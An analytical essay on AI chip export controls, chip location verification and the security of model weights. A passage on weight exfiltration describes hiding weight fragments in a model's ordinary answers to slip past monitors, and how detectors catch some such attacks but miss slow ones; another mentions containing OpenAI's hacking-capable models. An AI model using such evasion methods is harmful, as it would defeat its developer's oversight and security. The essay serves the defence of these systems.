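In January 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for China. Before then, officials refused licences for the H200 unless the applicant could overcome a presumption of denial. They now consider each application for a chip with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that the chip was already on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that:

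- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those to American customers
- the recipient will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export

The cap could still allow a large lawful trade. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to sell 500,000 to China. That is about three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

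The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the agency considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Under the rule, fewer legitimate buyers can order without government approval.

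| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to China | Case by case, with the conditions above |
| B200-class chips to China | Presumption of denial |
| H200-class chips sent to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China | Presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to the five high-risk countries | Licence required, with an exemption for American-owned companies |
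| Advanced chips for foreign data centres that rent significant capacity to Chinese-owned companies | Licence required, case by case |

The rule in the last row narrows a long-standing gap. Chinese companies could generally rent chips in foreign data centres lawfully, subject to end-use rules and sanctions lists, and Epoch AI leaves rented capacity out of its estimate. Since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, which draw about one megawatt. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the total covers linked data centres as well as single ones. Data centres already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

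Smaller rentals remain largely lawful, as do rentals for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products a shopper sees. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips below the threshold from each of several unconnected providers. Splitting rentals this way is less useful for training a large model, which needs the chips close together, than for running one. The rule is also difficult to enforce because a customer's real owner may be as hard to identify as a chip's.

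These rules also change what smugglers can earn. India's gold smuggling fell within a quarter when the government cut the import duty, and a lawful supply of H200s should similarly reduce the premium on smuggled ones. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. According to the Financial Times, more than $1 billion worth of AI chips was smuggled into China over the next three months. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to drop when Washington lifted the restriction in July, although China then restricted H20 imports itself. The lawful H200 trade does not reduce the premium on the B200, which smugglers already preferred.

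### How a chip can prove where it is

Nobody has to report where a chip is after its first sale, so CNAS proposes software that lets an owner prove that the chip is not in China. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

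maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If an owner says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a landmark server in Singapore, and a signal from the server to the chip and back takes 6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 900 km of Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so the round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds, or at least 20 over real cables, in which light travels about a third slower.

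A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a landmark but can't speed it up, so he can only make the chip seem further away than it is. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested, but the landmark can repeat the query. One fast reply in a hundred attempts is enough to show that the chip is nearby. Repeating the query avoids the problem that European pharmacists have with medicine codes, where nearly every alert is false and someone has to spend time checking it.

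The method is less precise near a border. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the maximum distance, so it would be hard to tell from a landmark in Hanoi whether a data centre is in Vietnam or southern China. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, since anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply. How strongly a missing reply suggests diversion depends on how many honest owners take part, as with a register of diamonds. Suppose that 3% of exported chips have been diverted and none of those reply. If half the lawful chips reply, a silent chip has a 6% chance of having been diverted. If 95% of the lawful chips reply, the chance rises to 38%, which would justify inspecting a warehouse full of silent chips.

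Location checks would improve detection much more than they would improve interdiction. A chip can reply to a check only when it is running, and a smuggled one would already be in China when it stopped replying. But officials would learn which chip was missing within weeks or months, and sales records would show who had bought it. In the Supermicro case, more than two years passed between the alleged start of the scheme and the charges. A seller who knew that missing chips would be noticed could be more careful about whom he supplied, and a buyer whose chips had gone missing would struggle to obtain more.

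Tracking also costs little compared with the price of a chip. A $10 registration fee would be 0.04% of the price of an H100, but more than many rough diamonds are worth. The value of each item therefore matters more for tracking than its value per kilogram.

Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that data centre operators can choose to install. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) connects it to the debate over compulsory tracking. The software helps honest operators prove where their chips are, but a diverter has no reason to install it.

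### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Congressional leaders plan to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other chip bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

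Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the defense bill for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, and Congress could publish the final text within days (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

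The committee's version requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips but lets the Commerce Department choose between on-site inspections, statements from the companies and location signals from the chips themselves. A company set up to divert chips would sign a false statement, as the trading companies that supplied Russia did, and it could use dummy servers to deceive inspectors on a scheduled visit. Of the three options, only signals do not depend on the owner's honesty or on what an inspector sees in a warehouse.

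The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill and in March 2026 called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia may privately disagree. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

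Cost is a weaker objection than feasibility. To take invented figures, if landmarks and staff cost $10 million a year and covered a million exported chips, each chip would cost $10 a year to check. Even at ten times that, the annual cost would be 0.4% of the price of an H100. Designing and testing the software would add an upfront cost, and chips deliberately kept off the internet would need another arrangement, probably inspections.

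Customers may also worry that a chip that reports its location could reveal other information. A location check needs only a signed random number and a measured delay, so it need not reveal what the chip is computing, and it can confirm the chip's distance from Singapore without giving an address. The firm running the landmarks would still learn which chips were online and when. Independent landmarks would keep that information from the chipmaker, but they would need funding and trust.

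The security objection to adding functions to chips is that attackers could exploit them. It is strongest against proposals to let a government switch chips off remotely, since an attacker who gained that power could shut down a data centre. A location check does not need a remote off switch, but foreign buyers may not trust that it comes without one. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors.

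Lost sales are the industry's main commercial worry. But in a letter to congressional leaders, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis say they expect reliable verification to speed up licence approvals and open new markets, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency. All three companies develop location technology and would profit from the bill. Their argument is still plausible for the five countries that now need licences, because a buyer in Malaysia who can prove where its chips are gives officials less reason to refuse a licence. It is less convincing for buyers elsewhere, who can order without a licence and might prefer an untracked chip from another supplier.

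Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, another 280,000 chips could reach China in that time. The requirement would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would not cover chips that smugglers have already delivered.

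## Model weights: controlling a file that can be copied

Smuggling an AI chip removes it from where it was held, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place and working. Material accounting, which can sometimes reveal stolen plutonium, would therefore show nothing missing.

Neither value density nor the interdiction rate is meaningful for a file. If police seized 99 of 100 stolen copies, the rate would be 99%, but whoever held the last copy could soon make 99 more. The police also could never be certain they had found every copy.

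Unreleased weights, like plutonium, have very few lawful holders, usually the developer, the cloud companies whose machines store and run the model, and sometimes a customer that runs its own copy. But a shortage of lawful buyers does less to expose someone who steals weights than someone who steals uranium, because the weights thief may not need a buyer. An intelligence service can use the file itself, and an employee with a grudge can post it anonymously. Having few holders helps mainly because there are fewer places to guard.

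### Gigabytes instead of kilograms

The nearest equivalent of value density for a file is its value per gigabyte. Unreleased weights have no market price, so the best available estimate of their value is the cost of training a substitute. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If a substitute would cost $100 million to train, the file is worth $100,000 per gigabyte. Cloud companies charge roughly ten cents to send a gigabyte out of their data centres, about a millionth of that value. Relative to value, moving the file therefore costs even less than moving diamonds.

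Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the owner limited outbound traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer would take 100 days.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced limits of this kind in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* calls them preliminary and explains that they turn the size of the weights into a security advantage. The company wants to make the limits low enough that it would very probably notice a theft before the thief had the whole file, even if the thief had already broken into its systems.

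Slowing a theft helps the owner in two ways. If monitors have a chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs n days escapes notice with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The weights also lose value during those days as training gets cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The table assumes that this pace continues and that p is 1%.

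| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance that nobody notices | Cost of training an equal model, against the cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, at one gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Over 99% | 100% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 90% | 97% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 37% | 75% |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | Under 0.01% | 6% |

If a thief copies a 1,000-gigabyte model at 10 gigabytes a day, the 900 gigabytes copied by day 90 are generally much less than nine-tenths as useful as the full model. Noticing the theft on day 90 is therefore almost as good as noticing it on day one, as long as the owner can cut the connection.

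*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how the thief can shorten the wait by compressing the file. At half a byte per parameter, the upload takes 50 days instead of 100. The paper still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Rough numbers help explain the disagreement. A service that answers a billion requests a day with three kilobytes of text each sends out three terabytes a day, three times the size of the example model, so a company-wide limit of 10 gigabytes could not work there. But a single server writing 1,000 words a second sends out only about half a gigabyte a day, so its owner could cap it at one gigabyte a day without affecting customers. A thief who controlled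 one such server would need almost three years to copy the model, but only ten days with 100 servers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a server send messages only in reply to incoming requests. A thief might then try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. To catch this, a checker reruns some of the requests on a trusted copy of the model and looks for answers that differ by more than chance would explain.

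*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a version of this check that can run after every answer, indefinitely, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. It caught the simpler attacks quickly on all four models. Some subtler attacks went undetected for at least 250 answers, but they carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word). At 0.03 bits per token, moving one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, or nine months of output from a service that writes a trillion tokens a day. The method can therefore greatly slow the theft of weights, but a password or an encryption key is small enough that it could still leak.

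### RAND's five security levels

Limits on outgoing data are one defence among many. RAND listed 38 ways to attack weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and military takeover, and interviewed about 30 specialists on how to stop them. It then set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds | Independent layers of security |
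|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on output built into the hardware | 4 |
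| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A model that serves customers has to be online, while plutonium can stay in a vault.

Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the "low tens", while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to read or copy the whole file. RAND also warns that strong protection on the main copy does little good if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

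The experts overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor. An administrator who copied the memory would get scrambled data. The owner can also withhold the decryption key until a machine proves it is running approved software. RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production use in mid-2024.

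Developers don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a specialist estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

### What the laboratories promise

Anthropic has published the most detail about its weight security, partly because its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it. The company first issued the policy in September 2023 (Anthropic 2023) and has revised it many times. Its current standard, ASL-3, involves more than 100 security controls and is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people have to approve any access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software.

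Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating it. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excludes all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. This is a large exclusion, because these people are best placed to copy the file, and most of the early uranium thieves in the former Soviet Union were also employees.

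State attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws are also out of scope. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's second risk report, Anthropic says that no leading AI developer can yet withstand them. Anthropic lists ten controls in its report but withholds caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the controls work, though publishing the caveats might help an attacker.

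*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that hold copies of them. The August report partly supports this by warning that new computing capacity is spread across providers whose security varies. Each provider that stores the weights adds a lawful holder, which makes weights a little less like plutonium, which has few lawful holders.

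Anthropic's plans for stronger protection have changed several times. In May 2026, it reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a system that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It aims to complete a strong majority of its many other planned improvements by July 2027.

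In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that the 2026 version of the policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry. This is more than Anthropic promises in its own standard.

OpenAI uses similar measures, including encrypted weights, approval by several people and restrictions on outgoing data, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company tightened its isolation and monitoring in August 2026 after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Those changes were meant to contain OpenAI's own models, which have become skilled at hacking, but an upload limit works the same way against a spy or an employee trying to send out the weights.

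### Leaks that came to light

The best-known leaks became public because somebody put the files online. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small American company, and its image-generating models soon circulated on the forum 4chan. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later a download link appeared on 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, where other users noticed that it answered like a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

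The LLaMA and Mistral leaks were cases of diversion, since the files came from people or firms that had received them lawfully. Both developers had shared weights outside the company, which fits the idea that a good becomes harder to control as more parties lawfully hold it. RAND counts one of the two leaks, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

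A government that stole weights would have no reason to publish them. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years, and several national security specialists told it that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The known leaks may therefore be as poor a guide to successful thefts as the arrests of amateur uranium sellers are.

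A model's owner can also fail to notice unauthorised use. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling firms were using models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had exploited a software flaw to obtain an access key. The models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights.

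Decoys are one way to notice a theft sooner. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included fake weight files that trigger an alarm when opened. Honest employees have almost no reason to open one, so nearly every alarm should be worth investigating, unlike the alerts European pharmacists get when they scan medicine packs.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can make weights traceable by hiding a mark in them. One method trains the model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret question. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy. Another method hides a pattern in the weights, which the owner can check only with access to the suspect file. With that access, the owner can also compare the two sets of weights directly. A copy's weights usually stay close to the original's even after further training, while models trained separately from different random starting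 points have very different weights.

A model can also carry accidental traces of its origin. In 2024 a model released by a group that included Stanford students turned out to derive from MiniCPM, an openly available Chinese model. The group's model could read characters from ancient bamboo slips, although the Chinese team had labelled the training data for that task itself and never published it.

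If a suspect model gives an owner's planted answers to secret questions, that is strong evidence of copying, but a model that doesn't give them may still be a copy. Suppose an owner plants answers to ten secret questions and treats three or more matches as evidence of copying. If an unrelated model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving each planted answer, its chance of giving at least three is about one in eight million. But if a thief retrains the stolen model, and the retraining has an 80% chance of erasing each planted answer, the owner would detect the copy only 32% of the time. These numbers are invented, but researchers have reported both marks that survive retraining and methods that remove them, so an owner can't assume that a mark will last.

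Marking each recipient's copy differently can also show who leaked a file. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, though users had recognised its style before the company commented. A mark helps only if somebody can query the copy or examine the file, just as an art register works only when a dealer searches it. If a government ran stolen weights on an isolated network, the owner could do neither.

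### When a theft matters

Stolen weights are worth little if anyone can download a comparable open-weight model for free. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China's embrace of open-weight models is closing the gap with American models. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, from the newsletter multipliercg, adds that most of the leading publicly known Chinese models are fully open. The gain from stealing a closed model is therefore roughly its lead over the best open one.

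A rival can also learn from a model without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that six Chinese companies were distilling models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

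Limits on outgoing data do little against distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more conversations and clearly improves the model trained on them at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. At 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 conversations total one gigabyte, a thousandth of the example file, and they are sent as answers to apparently ordinary customers. A model sold through paid access has millions of legitimate buyers, so preventing distillation resembles preventing chip diversion more than guarding plutonium.

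Anthropic's main defence is to shorten or paraphrase the reasoning that customers see, because that reasoning is especially useful for training other models. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced how much a copying model improved at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defence is not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get around it.

Anthropic expects stealing model weights to become more attractive if defences against distillation succeed, according to rud.is, because those defences and identity checks make every other route to the same capabilities harder. However, the know-how behind a model may be easier to steal than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can keep weights on a few secure servers, while training techniques exist in code, documents and employees' heads. Someone who learned the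 techniques would still have to pay for training, but could build a newer model than the one on the server.

Theft matters most when the developer's safeguards are not in the file. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with separate filters that block dangerous requests, and it offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. Anyone who stole the file would have the model without those filters. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a small group could afford to use stolen weights. Serving millions of people, however, would take many of the chips that export controls restrict.

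### The American export control and what replaced it

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have imposed the first export controls on model weights (Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*). It added a category for weights, 4E091, to the American export control list (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). The control would thus have covered only weights worth stealing, and its scope would have narrowed as open models improved.

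The threshold itself would have become outdated. If the computing power needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a developer in January 2027 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing power.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also tried to deal with weights that a foreign company trained on American machines. Under the rule, cloud providers that help certain foreign companies train a controlled model should ask whether the customer intends to export it. If the export requires a licence, the provider should apply for one or tell the customer to do so. This would have helped with lawful transfers but not with theft. The rule's strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad were more useful against theft.

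On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and damage diplomatic relations. The Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The chip rules the department issued in January and November 2026 cover hardware and the renting of computing power, but not exports of weights.

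Narrower controls remain. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* describes guidance, issued on the day of the withdrawal, that some activities may need a licence if the exporter knows that a model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries such as China. Stealing weights is also a crime under American hacking and trade secret laws, but those laws do not require the owner to guard the file.

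California and the European Union have begun to regulate the developers that own model weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's models under both laws. Neither law requires a particular RAND security level, so developers still largely decide how much security to buy, as private American holders of weapon-usable uranium did until 1970.
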